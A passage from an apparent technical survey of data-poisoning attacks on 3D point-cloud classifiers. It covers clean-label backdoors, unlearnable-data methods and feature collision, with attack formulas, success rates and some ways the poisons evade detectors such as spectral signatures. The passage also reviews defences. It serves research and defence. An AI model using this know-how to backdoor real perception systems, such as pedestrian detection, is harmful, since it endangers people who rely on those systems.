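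| DGCNN | 46.8% (92.8%) | 50.9% (89.4%) | 66.6% (97.7%) |
| PointCNN | 63.4% (91.5%) | 61.2% (88.4%) | 51.4% (97.7%) |

In *STONE*, Shan and colleagues give PointCBA's success rate as 45% to 66% and call the attack impractical. Their range leaves out the 82.5% on PointNet. Whether a 50% success rate is practical also depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads scans to an online service can try another object after a failure, but someone who needs a car to misclassify a particular pedestrian may get only one chance.

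The ablation on PointNet++ shows how much the rotation contributes. "Feature distance" is the average distance between a poisoned sample's features and those of its class.

| Measure | No rotation | Random rotation | Optimised rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, ModelNet10 | 23.8% | 40.2% | 53.8% |
| Success rate, ShapeNetPart | 19.0% | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Feature distance, ModelNet10 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
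| Feature distance, ShapeNetPart | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.21 |

Attack success rises with feature distance on both datasets, as the two-feature example suggests. Random rotation alone accounts for over half of the gain on ModelNet10 and about three quarters on ShapeNetPart. An attacker who cannot train the classifier in step 1, for lack of access to the clean training set, could therefore still get most of the benefit from random rotation.

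The choice of target class matters much more without false labels than with them. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the success rate was 23.1% for bathtubs, the rarest class, and 64.5% for chairs, the most common. Half of the bathtubs is only about 54 objects, while half of the chairs is about 440. Across the ten classes, the correlation between a class's share of the data and the success rate is about 0.7, but nightstands (5.0% of the data) reached 59.6% and toilets (8.6%) only 46.2%.

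Poisoning more of a class soon stops improving the attack's success rate. When Li and colleagues poisoned 7% of the whole set, or about 70% of the tables, the success rate on PointNet++ was still only 54%.

The poisoned samples also work on architectures other than the one used to compute the rotations. Samples made with PointNet++ gave success rates of 68.1% on PointNet, 60.6% on PointCNN and 38.3% on DGCNN. If these rates are for ModelNet10, not knowing the architecture lowers the attacker's success rate by 3 to 14 percentage points.

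PointCBA is more sensitive to the ball's position than PointPBA-I, its dirty-label counterpart. Randomly shifting the ball lowered PointCBA's success rate to as little as 19.9% but hardly changed PointPBA-I's. This would be a serious problem for a physical attack, because nobody can place a real ball exactly.

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, a later paper, gives a rough estimate of how often the ball fools an unpoisoned model. It used existing backdoor triggers as plain evasion attacks, and the ball succeeded 23.66% of the time. The ball sat in the middle of the cube instead of in a corner, and any wrong label probably counted as a success. The ball should push a much smaller share of objects into one chosen class, so the poisoning must account for most of PointCBA's effect. The same test gave 9.66% for IRBA and 9.20% for IBAPC, which is not far above the ordinary error rate of these classifiers.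 This makes it less likely that IBAPC's joint training mostly produces evasion, at least against separately trained models.

### Poisoning MorphNet: a network that makes the trigger

Tian and colleagues use neither a ball nor a rotation, but a trained generator, MorphNet, that reshapes the object. Each pass through it has four steps:

1. A small network computes features from the points.
2. One branch carries these features forward unchanged, to preserve the object's overall shape.
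3. The other branch compresses them into a short code, attaches the target class as a list of zeros with a single 1, and expands the result into new features for every point.
4. A second small network combines the two branches and outputs new coordinates.

The expansion in step 3 resembles the folding in iBA's autoencoder, but it starts from points sampled from a sphere instead of a flat grid, which allows any number of points. Tian and colleagues run two such blocks in sequence and feed the second block both the original object and the first block's output.

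They train the generator to minimise three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t,\,x}\Big[-\log f_t\big(M(x,t)\big)+\lambda\, d\big(x,M(x,t)\big)+\theta\, D\big(M(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

*M*(*x*, *t*) is the reshaped version of object *x* for target class *t*. In the first term, *f<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that a clean PointNet gives to the target class, which the generator learns to raise. The second term is the Chamfer distance to the original object, and Tian and colleagues also apply this term to the first block's output. The third term discourages stray points. It takes each point's average distance to its three nearest neighbours and averages the 30 largest of these values. They call the version with this denoising term MorphNet\* and the version without it MorphNet.

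The weight *λ* controls how visible the changes are. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.02 raised the average success rate from 40.6% to 82.4% and the Chamfer distance from 2.12 to 3.81. Lowering it further to 0.01 added less than one percentage point of success but increased the distance to 6.37. The second block raised success from 57.4% to 82.4% with a much smaller increase in distance, from 3.68 to 3.81.

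The attacker then reshapes 30% of the training samples in every class and keeps their original labels. At test time, the attacker passes any object through the generator with the desired class. The table shows success rates on ModelNet40, averaged over all 40 target classes. The last column applies statistical outlier removal (SOR) to the test objects before the victim's classifier receives them.

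| Version | Victim | No filter | SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphNet | PointNet | 82.4% | 5.6% |
| MorphNet | DGCNN | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| MorphNet | PointNet++ | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| MorphNet\* | PointNet | 62.8% | 17.7% |
| MorphNet\* | DGCNN | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| MorphNet\* | PointNet++ | 39.1% | 14.6% |

Each of the 40 classes is the target once, so real members of the target class can account for at most 2.5 percentage points of these averages. That is a small part of the 82.4%, but it could be nearly half of the 5.6%. SOR therefore disables the basic attack almost completely. This result suggests that the trigger depends heavily on a few stray points, although Tian and colleagues describe it as hidden in fine surface detail.

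The denoising term triples the success rate under SOR to 17.7%, which is still low, and reduces it by about 20 points against victims who don't filter. The pattern is similar on ShapeNetCore v2, where SOR lowers the success rate from 76.7% to 4.8% for MorphNet and from 57.2% to 15.1% for MorphNet\*.

Augmentation during training reduced MorphNet's success rate less. Random rotation lowered it to 58.1%, random scaling and jitter to 73.3%, and all three together to 53.9%.

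Tian and colleagues also adapted two clean-label attacks from images and video. On five target classes, these succeeded 11.7% and 18.3% of the time, compared with 75.5% for MorphNet. The two adapted attacks were weak baselines, however. The image attack, for example, rearranges 20 points into a straight line, and PointCBA, using a simple ball, did far better than either on ModelNet40.

### MorphNet's tests against two detectors

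Spectral signatures is a method for finding poisoned training samples. It computes a classifier's features for every sample in a class, finds the direction in which those features vary most, and ranks the samples by how closely they align with it. A fixed trigger tends to dominate that direction, so the poisoned samples rank highest.

Tian and colleagues marked the top half of each class as suspicious. On average, 38.03% of the suspicious samples were poisoned, compared with 30% of the class as a whole. In a class of 200 objects with 60 poisoned ones, the top half would contain about 38 of the 60. If the victim deleted that half, they would lose 62 good samples and still have 22 poisoned ones among the remaining 100.

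They contrast the 38% with the 93.3% reported for a fixed trigger in earlier work. The two figures can't be directly comparable, because if 30% of a class is poisoned and half of the class is marked suspicious, even a perfect ranking makes only 60% of the suspicious samples poisoned. A random ranking would give 30%, so the method still did poorly against MorphNet, but not as poorly as the contrast implies.

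Neural Cleanse examines the trained model. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign any input to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. An anomaly score above 2 counts as a detection.

The method cannot work when the attacker targets every class, since no class stands out. Tian and colleagues therefore poisoned a single class for this test, and the score stayed below 2. They suggest that no single change can imitate a trigger that differs from object to object.

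### How much of MorphNet's success is evasion

Both detectors would also find little if the poisoned model had only a very weak backdoor, which is a real possibility because the generator trains against a clean PointNet.

Tian and colleagues' poisoning method adds to the doubt. A poisoned chair keeps the label "chair", and their generator reshapes it to look more like a chair to the classifier, whereas PointCBA makes a sample look less like its class. In the two-feature example, a poisoned sample has almost no influence on training if the classifier already got it right and the poisoning raises the classifier's confidence.

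The description of the method could also mean that the attack reshapes chairs towards other classes but keeps the label "chair". Training on these examples would teach the victim model to ignore the changes, as in adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion. The reported success would then be even harder to attribute to a backdoor.

There is some evidence on the other side. The success rate rises with the poisoning rate, perhaps because the poison makes the network rely more on details that it already used a little. Evasion inputs also transfer badly between networks, so the generator probably would not fool a separately trained PointNet 82.4% of the time without help from the poison. The evasion attack by Xiang and colleagues did far worse, but it added only 32 points per object, whereas MorphNet can move all 2,048.

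*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* provides an indirect comparison by using existing evasion attacks as backdoor triggers, two of which succeeded 58.10% and 59.54% of the time. Changes that fool a clean model well evidently don't make especially good triggers, which makes it less likely that the backdoor alone explains MorphNet's 82.4%.

Without a success rate on an unpoisoned classifier, it is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor and how much from evasion, but evasion seems likely to account for a substantial share. This matters in practice because an attacker with a surrogate model needs no access to the training data for any success that comes from evasion.

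### PointNCBW: a trigger that rules a class out

Wei and colleagues use a clean-label backdoor to protect a dataset instead of attacking its users. The owner of a public dataset may allow only academic use but cannot see what data a company used to train its model. If the owner plants a backdoor in the data before release, any model trained on it will react to the trigger, and the owner can check for this by querying the model a few times.

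Their method, PointNCBW, reverses the trigger's effect. PointCBA teaches a network that a ball means "table", while PointNCBW teaches it that a ball means "not a keyboard". The owner prepares the data in four steps:

1. Choose a target class, such as "keyboard", and pick 1% of the whole training set from the other classes.
2. Rotate each picked object so that a surrogate model's features for it come as close as possible to those of real keyboards. The search tries 30 random orientations and improves the best one by gradient descent.
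3. Shift individual points slightly to bring the features closer still, with a penalty on large shifts.
4. Replace about 50 of the object's 1,024 points with a small sphere, and keep the original label.

The rotation in step 2 minimises the average distance

$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{X_t\in D_t} D\big(\phi(X\,S(\theta)),\,\phi(X_t)\big)$$

where *S*(*θ*) is the rotation matrix and *D<sub>t</sub>* is a sample of real keyboards. PointCBA pushes an object's features away from its own class, whereas this method pulls them towards a chosen other class.

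The result is a clean-label sample with the main advantage of a false label. In the example with tables and chairs, suppose a chair's disguise changes its shape feature from −1 to +1. The classifier now gives it a 98.2% probability of being a table, but its label is still "chair". If the object also has a ball, only the ball can explain the label. Training then pushes the ball weight as strongly as it would with a false label, but in the negative direction.

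The ablation fits this account. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, adding the sphere without any disguise never made the model misclassify the triggered keyboards. Shifting points alone made it misclassify 18.4% of them, rotation alone 78.8%, and the full method 82.1%. Rotation accounts for most of the attack's success, as it does in PointCBA.

Wei and colleagues compared PointNCBW with PointCBA at a poisoning rate of 1% of the whole set. The rates below are given for PointNet first, then PointNet++.

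| Dataset (classes) | PointCBA | PointNCBW |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 (40) | 31.3% / 50.9% | 82.1% / 85.6% |
| ShapeNetPart (16) | 64.8% / 68.6% | 93.1% / 97.6% |
| PartNet (24) | 34.3% / 54.0% | 86.2% / 88.4% |

PointCBA has to make the classifier label objects from every other class as keyboards, whereas PointNCBW only has to make it label keyboards as anything else. PointNCBW's task is easier, so the table doesn't show that it would be the better choice for an attacker who wants a specific wrong label.

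Wei and colleagues attribute PointCBA's lower success rates to a limit on how much data it can poison. An attacker who can alter only samples from the target class can poison at most 1/*K* of a balanced dataset with *K* classes, or 2.5% for 40 classes. To test this explanation, they used subsets of ModelNet40 with different numbers of classes. With more than 30 classes, PointCBA's success rate fell below 40%, while PointNCBW's stayed above 80%.

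But if they kept the poisoning rate at 1%, as in their main experiment, it was below 1/*K* for every number of classes, so the ceiling can't have caused the fall. More likely, PointCBA's trigger has to override more kinds of shape when there are more classes. Li and colleagues' results show no consistent drop from ModelNet10 to ModelNet40, although their target class also changed.

### Proving ownership

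The owner measures the model's "keyboard" probability for real keyboards, first without the sphere (*P<sub>b</sub>*) and then with it (*P<sub>v</sub>*). The owner then uses a statistical test to check whether the average drop *P<sub>b</sub>* − *P<sub>v</sub>* exceeds a margin *τ* of 0.2. For a PointNet trained on the marked ModelNet40 data, the average drop was 0.87 and the p-value was about 10<sup>−57</sup>.

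Wei and colleagues also ran the control that the main texts of the PointCBA and MorphNet papers lack. The sphere lowered the probability by only 0.02 on a PointNet trained on clean data, and a different trigger lowered it by 0.01 on the marked model, so neither result would lead to an accusation.

The margin is essential because with *τ* = 0, the clean model's tiny but consistent drop gave a p-value of 10<sup>−11</sup>, which would have led the owner to accuse an innocent company. ModelNet40 has only 20 test keyboards, too few for a p-value as small as 10<sup>−57</sup>, so the researchers probably tested on training keyboards too. An owner could also use training keyboards, but the success rate on new ones may differ.

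The mark worked when the surrogate and the suspicious model had different architectures, with success rates from 64.8% to 100% across the combinations of four networks. It also survived attempts to remove it, with a success rate of 82.0% after statistical outlier removal (SOR) and 81.5% after further training on a fifth of the clean samples. When the person training the model knew the method and regularly rotated every sample to move its features away from their current position, the rate fell to 75.6%.

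Random rotation by up to 180° in either direction reduced the attack success rate only to 78.2%, which is surprising for a method that depends on a carefully chosen orientation. The augmentation may have been milder than the 180° range suggests, because clean accuracy fell by only half a point, whereas full rotation about all axes lowered the accuracy of Ning and colleagues' model by about eight points on KITTI.

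Wei and colleagues call the rotations subtle, but their search covers all orientations, with no limit like PointCBA's 25°. A chair lying on its back would stand out in a dataset of upright objects. The owner's main protection against detection is probably that the altered objects are spread across many classes. At a rate of 1%, about 98 altered objects are spread over 39 classes, whereas PointCBA, as Li and colleagues used it, alters about 170 of the 344 toilets in ModelNet40's training set.

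They also consider the backdoor a minor threat if misused, because it affects one class and doesn't let the attacker choose the wrong label. That underestimates the danger when the class is "pedestrian". In a two-class task such as the KITTI one used by Xiang and colleagues, any object not classified as a human is classified as a vehicle, so the reversed trigger gives the attacker a targeted backdoor with clean labels.

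### Clean-label work in 2025 and 2026

Progress on clean-label attacks against point-cloud classifiers has been slow. *STONE* describes PointCBA-S, a 2025 successor to PointCBA that has a higher success rate but works only on objects from particular source classes. The title of the PointCBA-S paper attributes the effect to "feature entanglement", so the attack presumably moves the poisoned samples' features towards the source class. According to *STONE*, nobody has achieved a clean-label attack that works on any object and lets the attacker choose among several target classes. MorphNet aimed to do this in 2021, and whether it succeeded depends on how much of its effect is evasion.

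Parsons and Li extended clean-label poisoning to lidar detectors in 2026 with *Mirage*. They say that earlier clean-label attacks on point clouds covered only classification, and they consider detectors harder to poison with clean labels than with dirty ones.

Clean-label attacks on images face the same difficulty. *FFCBA* (2025), which aims to attack many classes at once without false labels, notes that such attacks generally struggle to reach stable success rates. Choosing the poisoned samples more carefully may help. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the target-class images by how hard they are to classify and poisons the hardest ones. A network can recognise an ordinary stop sign without a trigger, but it may need the trigger to classify a very unusual one. Poisoning harder images gave higher success rates than picking images at random.

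The attacker in *Wicked Oddities* has data only for the target class and knows nothing about the victim's model or the other classes. That is much less than PointCBA requires. PointCBA picks its samples at random, so choosing the most unusual ones first might raise its success rate or allow smaller rotations. Li and colleagues did not test this.

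## Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

An availability attack uses poisoned training data, usually with clean labels, and aims to make the trained model fail on ordinary objects without a trigger. Data owners can use the same technique before releasing a dataset to make it nearly useless for training, or "unlearnable". Most research on availability attacks for point clouds aims to protect data in this way.

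### Two recipes from image research

Both recipes add small shifts, called noise, to the training samples and rely on the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. If the network gives a chair a 90% probability of being a chair, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11.

Error-minimising noise makes the training samples too easy. The poisoner trains a network and, alongside it, looks for the shifts *δ* that lower its loss the most:

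$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\in D}\big[L(f(X+\delta;\theta),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

Here *θ* is the network's weights, *D* is the training set, and *ε* limits the size of the shifts. If the shifts raise the chair's probability to 99.9%, the loss falls to 0.001. The shifts lower the loss by giving all chairs a common pattern that is easier to learn than the shape of a chair. A network trained on these samples relies on the pattern, learns little about shape, and fails on ordinary chairs, which lack it.

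Error-maximising noise plants features of the wrong class. The poisoner first trains a network on clean data, which fixes its weights at *θ*\*, and then looks for shifts that raise its loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\in D}\big[L(f(X+\delta;\theta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

For example, the shifts might make the network mistake a chair for a table and give "chair" a probability of 1%, so the loss is 4.6. The sample keeps the label "chair", so a new network trained on it learns that these table features mean "chair" and later misclassifies real tables. In the targeted version, the poisoner chooses which wrong class the sample imitates.

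### Why the recipes fail on point clouds

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tried both methods in *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds*. They let each coordinate change by up to 0.08 in clouds that span −1 to 1, so a point could move by up to 0.14. A similarly small limit on each pixel's change produces faint noise in an image. But if 1,024 points cover a sphere of radius 1, neighbouring points are only about 0.11 apart, so the shifted points can clearly stick out from the surface.

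The obvious remedy is to limit the Chamfer distance instead. A fixed limit is hard to enforce, so Zhu and colleagues added the distance to the objective as a penalty with weight *β*. This made the noise much harder to see but less damaging. With error-maximising noise, once the network misclassifies the altered chair, shrinking the distance improves the objective most, so the search settles on a weak change that is barely enough to cause the misclassification.

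For error-minimising noise, they prove an upper limit on the distance. The poisoner could always leave the data alone and train the best possible network on it, with a loss of *L*<sub>clean</sub> and a distance of zero. The best poison must score at least as well on loss and penalty combined, so its average distance *d* satisfies

$$d\le\frac{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\min}}{\beta}$$

where *L*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest loss that any shifts could achieve. Networks usually fit clean training data almost perfectly, so *L*<sub>clean</sub> is close to zero and leaves little room for noise.

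This is probably not the whole explanation, because noise can be effective even when it changes the point clouds very little. The noise that worked best on ModelNet40 had a Chamfer distance below 0.001. On PointNet++, the way the points moved evidently mattered more than the distance. The penalised error-minimising noise had a larger Chamfer distance than the successful noise (0.00132 against 0.00089), but accuracy was still 87.5%, compared with 31.1% for the successful noise.

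### A different loss for the noise

Zhu and colleagues' own method, FC-EM, trains the network with the ordinary loss but uses another loss to shift the points. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the network on the altered samples.
2. Hold the network fixed and shift the points so that its features for objects of the same class become more alike and those for different classes less alike, with a penalty on the Chamfer distance.

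For sample *j* in a batch *B*, the loss in step 2 is

$$L_{fc}(j)=-\log\frac{\sum_{k\in B,\;y_k=y_j}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in B}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}$$

where *s<sub>jk</sub>* is the cosine similarity between the features of samples *j* and *k*, and *τ* is 0.1. Suppose a chair has a similarity of 0.5 to another chair and 0.4 to a table. Leaving out its comparison with itself, the loss is 0.31. Shifts that change the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the loss to 0.0003.

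Ordinary training does not lower this loss, and in one test the loss rose. Fitting the clean data well therefore no longer removes the incentive to shift the points.

The table gives accuracy on clean test objects. "Error-min." and "Error-max." are the image recipes with the limit of 0.08, and "Error-max." uses the targeted version of its recipe.

| Dataset | Classifier | No poison | Error-min. | Error-max. | FC-EM |
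|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 90.7% | 83.0% | 62.0% | 27.7% |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 93.1% | 82.4% | 56.3% | 31.1% |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 92.6% | 80.7% | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| ModelNet40 | PCT | 92.0% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| ModelNet40 | PointMLP | 93.8% | 72.2% | 45.3% | 21.9% |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 74.9% | 63.7% | 49.7% | 33.2% |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet++ | 85.5% | 66.8% | 34.8% | 27.7% |
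| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 81.1% | 46.8% | 26.7% | 23.4% |
| OmniObject3D | PointNet | 72.6% | 45.4% | 45.6% | 20.1% |
| Generated faces | PointNet | 98.1% | 53.5% | 46.9% | 11.0% |

FC-EM lowered accuracy the most in every row, but its margin was much smaller on ScanObjectNN, which contains real scans. With DGCNN, its margin over error-maximising noise was only three percentage points.

On IntrA, a medical dataset of blood vessels with and without aneurysms, Zhu and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of aneurysms found with the share of aneurysm predictions that are correct. FC-EM lowered it from 0.667 to 0.285 on PointNet, from 0.821 to zero on PointNet++, and from 0.741 to zero on DGCNN. The two networks that scored zero classified every vessel as healthy, so they were still right about the healthy ones.

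The poisoner doesn't need to know the architecture. On ModelNet40, noise made with any one of PointNet, PointNet++ or DGCNN left the other two with 31% to 38% accuracy. The researchers who designed the noise consider it fairly subtle, although they admit that some points bunch together, and they didn't test whether people notice.

Someone training on the poisoned data may not notice anything wrong. Training and validation accuracy both approached 100% within the first few epochs, while accuracy on clean test data stayed low. The validation samples evidently came from the poisoned set, so testing on a held-out part of a downloaded dataset would not reveal the poisoning.

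A user who suspects poisoning can recover much of the lost accuracy. For PointNet on ModelNet40, two forms of adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.7% to 49.6% and 52.8%, respectively. IF-Defense, which reconstructs the object's surface to repair altered clouds, raised it to 75.7%. Zhu and colleagues say that FC-EM outperforms the other attacks under every defence, but under IF-Defense its lead over untargeted error-maximising noise was less than 0.1 percentage points.

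### One transformation per class

*Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents UMT, a method that creates a shortcut without optimisation by giving each class its own rotation and size. If all chairs are turned by 40° and all tables by 90°, a network can tell them apart by orientation without learning much about their shapes.

An experiment with PointNet on ModelNet10 shows why the transformation has to depend on the class. Accuracy was 89.3% on the original data, 87.8% when every object was shrunk by its own random factor, 79.4% when all objects were shrunk by the same factor, and 20.8% when each class had its own factor.

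Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network learns the transformations. After training with one rotation per class, PointNet classified 99.7% of test objects correctly when each class had the same rotation as in training. When the researchers swapped the rotations between classes, accuracy fell to 10.7%.

By default, UMT rotates the point clouds in each class by up to 120° about one axis and up to 15° about the other two, then shrinks them to 60–80% of their original size. For 40 classes, it draws four angles per axis and assigns 40 of the 64 possible combinations, one to each class. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 classifiers.

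| Dataset (classes) | Original data | UMT |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 (10) | 89.6% | 23.6% |
| ModelNet40 (40) | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| ShapeNetPart (16) | 97.5% | 30.7% |
| ScanObjectNN (15) | 66.9% | 25.4% |
| KITTI (2) | 98.8% | 47.3% |

With only two classes, the result on KITTI is about what guessing would achieve.

### How an authorised user undoes it

The owner can reverse UMT exactly. If *X* holds the original points of an object of class *c*, one per column, the altered object and its restoration are

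$$X_u=\lambda_c R_c X,\qquad X=\frac{1}{\lambda_c}R_c^{\top}X_u$$

where *R<sub>c</sub>* is the class's rotation matrix and *λ<sub>c</sub>* its scale. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation. For example, a 90° turn about the vertical axis and a scale of 0.7 move the point (0.5, 0, 0.2) to (0, 0.35, 0.14). Dividing by 0.7 and turning back by 90° restores it.

The restoration has three steps:

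1. The owner sends the authorised user three angles and a scale for each class, or 160 numbers for ModelNet40, through a secure channel.
2. The user reads each object's label, which is still correct, to find the right four numbers.
3. The user applies the inverse transformation to every object and trains as usual.

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy then returns to about the level achieved with the original data. FC-EM has no such key, so a data owner using it would have to send authorised users the original files.

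UMT's simple transformations make it easy to undo, but they also help unauthorised users. Networks designed to ignore rotation or scaling defeat that part of the method. On ModelNet40, RIConv, a rotation-invariant network, reached 88.3% accuracy when UMT used only rotation, and 3DGCN, a scale-invariant network, reached 88.7% when it used only scaling. When UMT used both, their accuracy was only 24.4% and 26.6%. *PointAPA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, describes an attack that has this weakness because it uses only one rotation per class. To make UMT harder to defeat, Wang and colleagues suggest adding shears and twists, which are also reversible.

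Random rotation and scaling during training raised the average accuracy of ten networks on ModelNet40 to 56.2%, still below the 84.9% reached on the original data. PointMLP reached 78.9%. This test probably understates how much augmentation can help, because the researchers used the same random angle for all three axes, which covers only a small part of the possible orientations.

Normalisation may be an even simpler countermeasure, since it would remove UMT's scaling and leave only the rotation, which doesn't affect RIConv. Wang and colleagues decided against shifting objects because preprocessing easily undoes it, but preprocessing undoes uniform scaling just as easily. They don't list normalisation among the countermeasures they tested. An unauthorised user could also straighten one object from each class by hand and apply the same correction to the rest of that class.

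### Why the poisoner needs the whole dataset

Both FC-EM and UMT assume that the poisoner alters every training sample. Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when some samples stay clean:

| Share of the whole set altered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27.7% |
| 99% | 65.2% |
| 95% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 79.4% |
| 80% | 82.3% |
| 60% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 87.1% |

On ModelNet40, 1% of the training set is about 98 objects, or two or three per class, and leaving these clean more than doubled accuracy. Even the small losses in the lower rows may come partly from having fewer clean objects to train on, rather than from the noise. A fair comparison would need a network trained on the clean objects alone, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

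An outside attacker who contributes a few samples is therefore unlikely to lower overall accuracy in this way. A backdoor requires far fewer poisoned samples, and the attack by Xiang and colleagues needed only 15 poisoned objects. A dataset publisher could alter every sample, but a victim who added a little clean data from elsewhere would undo much of the damage.

The assumption suits an owner who wants to prevent unauthorised training, such as a hospital with patient scans, because the owner controls every sample before release. Even then, the protection could fail if a small part of the original data leaks or if the unauthorised user has a few similar scans. The owner also can't strengthen the noise in copies already downloaded.

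Wang and colleagues mixed classes whose objects all had the same transformation with classes in which each object had its own random one, and accuracy rose with the proportion of the second kind. They don't report mixing UMT samples with untouched ones, so their results don't show how many clean objects would be enough to defeat UMT.

*Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) also found that poisoning by an outside attacker had a small effect, with one exception. The classifier was trained on two ModelNet classes with 1,500 objects each. The attacker deleted a random half of the points from some objects of one class and kept their labels. At a poisoning rate of 40%, apparently of that class, the F1 score was still 0.93.

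The exception was a victim who trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces synthetic samples, on the poisoned objects and then trained the classifier on the GAN's output for that class. The F1 score then fell to 0.79. Lazrag and colleagues conclude that the GAN amplifies the poison, although some researchers had expected it to clean the data by reproducing only common features. One likely reason is that the GAN can pass on the damage to any object it produces, which leaves the classifier without intact examples to learn from.

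The reported "attack success rates" of 5.8% without the GAN and 17.6% with it are the additional objects of the poisoned class that the classifier missed after the attack, as a share of all test objects. That class made up half of the test set, so the classifier missed about an additional 12% of the class's objects without the GAN and 35% with it.

### Poisoning aimed at a single test object

The attack on single test photos by Shafahi and colleagues uses a method called feature collision. (FC-EM borrows the term but uses it for features of a whole class.) To make a network label a particular dog photo "fish", the attacker starts with a fish photo *x<sub>b</sub>* and looks for a poison image *x* that minimises

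$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2$$

where *φ* gives the network's internal features and *x<sub>t</sub>* is the dog photo. The result still looks like a fish, and its label "fish" is correct, but its features nearly match the dog's. When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes moves to put the poison image on the fish side, and the dog photo moves with it.

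The attack depends on the victim using almost the same features as the attacker. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two images with similar features in one network may have quite different features in another. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), the attack also fails if the victim updates the layers that compute the features, because the two images then no longer have similar features.

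No published work appears to demonstrate feature collision against a point-cloud classifier. The optimisation should be feasible, since PointNCBW, the dataset watermark by Wei and colleagues, already rotates objects and shifts their points so that their features resemble those of another class. The victim's training is a bigger obstacle, because the point-cloud experiments described so far mostly train the whole network, which changes the features the attack relies on.

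A physical target would add another difficulty because each new scan of an object contains different points. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) addresses a similar problem with photographs by using several images of the target object to make the poison. The attack then worked on new images of that object. An attacker could try the same with several scans of one car.

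## Detecting and removing point-cloud backdoors

Someone who trains a model can clean the training set. A buyer of a finished model has only the model and perhaps a few clean objects, and an operator may have to judge suspicious inputs one at a time. The defences available to each also assume something about the trigger, such as that it occupies one small region, and many newer triggers don't meet these assumptions.

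### Cleaning the training set

The simplest defenses available to the trainer are preprocessing steps. Outlier removal deletes many triggers made of added points. Rotation augmentation disables triggers that simply rotate the point cloud, and it weakens IRBA's trigger, which bends the cloud.

The trainer can also try to find the poisoned samples and delete them. Spectral signatures, a method that ranks samples by their internal features, did poorly against MorphNet, and two later attacks also withstand it. Ning and colleagues tested it on SRBA, their attack that places the trigger in intensity or surface normals. They scored 3,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples per dataset and found no clear difference between the two groups. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (CVPR 2026) presents UAtt3D, an attack that spreads an object's points evenly over its surface. UAtt3D still succeeded 87.2% of the time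 after the training set was cleaned with spectral signatures, compared with 92.1% in an undefended test on DGCNN.

Human inspection may not help against UAtt3D either. When participants in the same study picked the best-quality object from four pictures, they chose the UAtt3D version in 81% of the questions that included one, and an unaltered object in only 19% of the questions that included one. They weren't asked to look for tampering, but someone who deletes damaged-looking objects from a dataset would probably keep the poisoned ones. A computer might do better, since the attack makes the spacing between points unusually regular. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, the paper's measure of unevenness fell from 365 to 157.

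Honest contributors to a shared dataset could also help to protect the model. *Vigilante Defender* (Palanisamy Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these contributors add harmless "vaccination" triggers to their own data. They find the triggers by querying the model and using particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The summary reports a marked drop in attack success on models such as PointNet and DGCNN, but it gives no figures, so the drop is hard to judge.

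Defenders can also rebuild every object before using it. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* describes one such defence, cross-modal object restoration, which uses a second type of data to reconstruct the cloud without the trigger. Yang and colleagues showed that attackers can backdoor reconstruction models too, so the defender has to train the rebuilding network on trusted data. Attacks such as iBA use an autoencoder's errors as the trigger, so restoring a clean object could add the trigger if the defender's network makes similar errors.

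### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) built a detector for their own attack, which adds points to an object. They assume the defender cannot see the training set or train a classifier, but has a few clean objects (ten per class in the experiments).

The detector repeats the attacker's search on the finished model. If the model has a backdoor from chairs to toilets, there should be a position close to the chairs where an added point makes the model label most of them as toilets. In a clean model, any such position usually lies further away. For source class *s* and target class *t*, the ideal search is

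$$\min_{c\in\mathbb{R}^3}\sum_{X\in D_s} d(c,X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s}\mathbb{1}\big[f(X\cup\{c\})=t\big]\ge\pi$$

The notation is the same as in the attacker's search, except that *D<sub>s</sub>* contains the defender's own objects of class *s*. The required share *π* is 0.9. The search adds only one point because the backdoor depends mostly on the cluster's position, not its shape.

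Covering every pair of 40 classes would take 1,560 searches, and for many pairs no suitable position exists near the objects. Xiang and colleagues therefore run one search per source class, for the nearest position that makes the model give 90% of the objects *any* wrong label. The most common wrong label becomes the suspected target. Each search minimises

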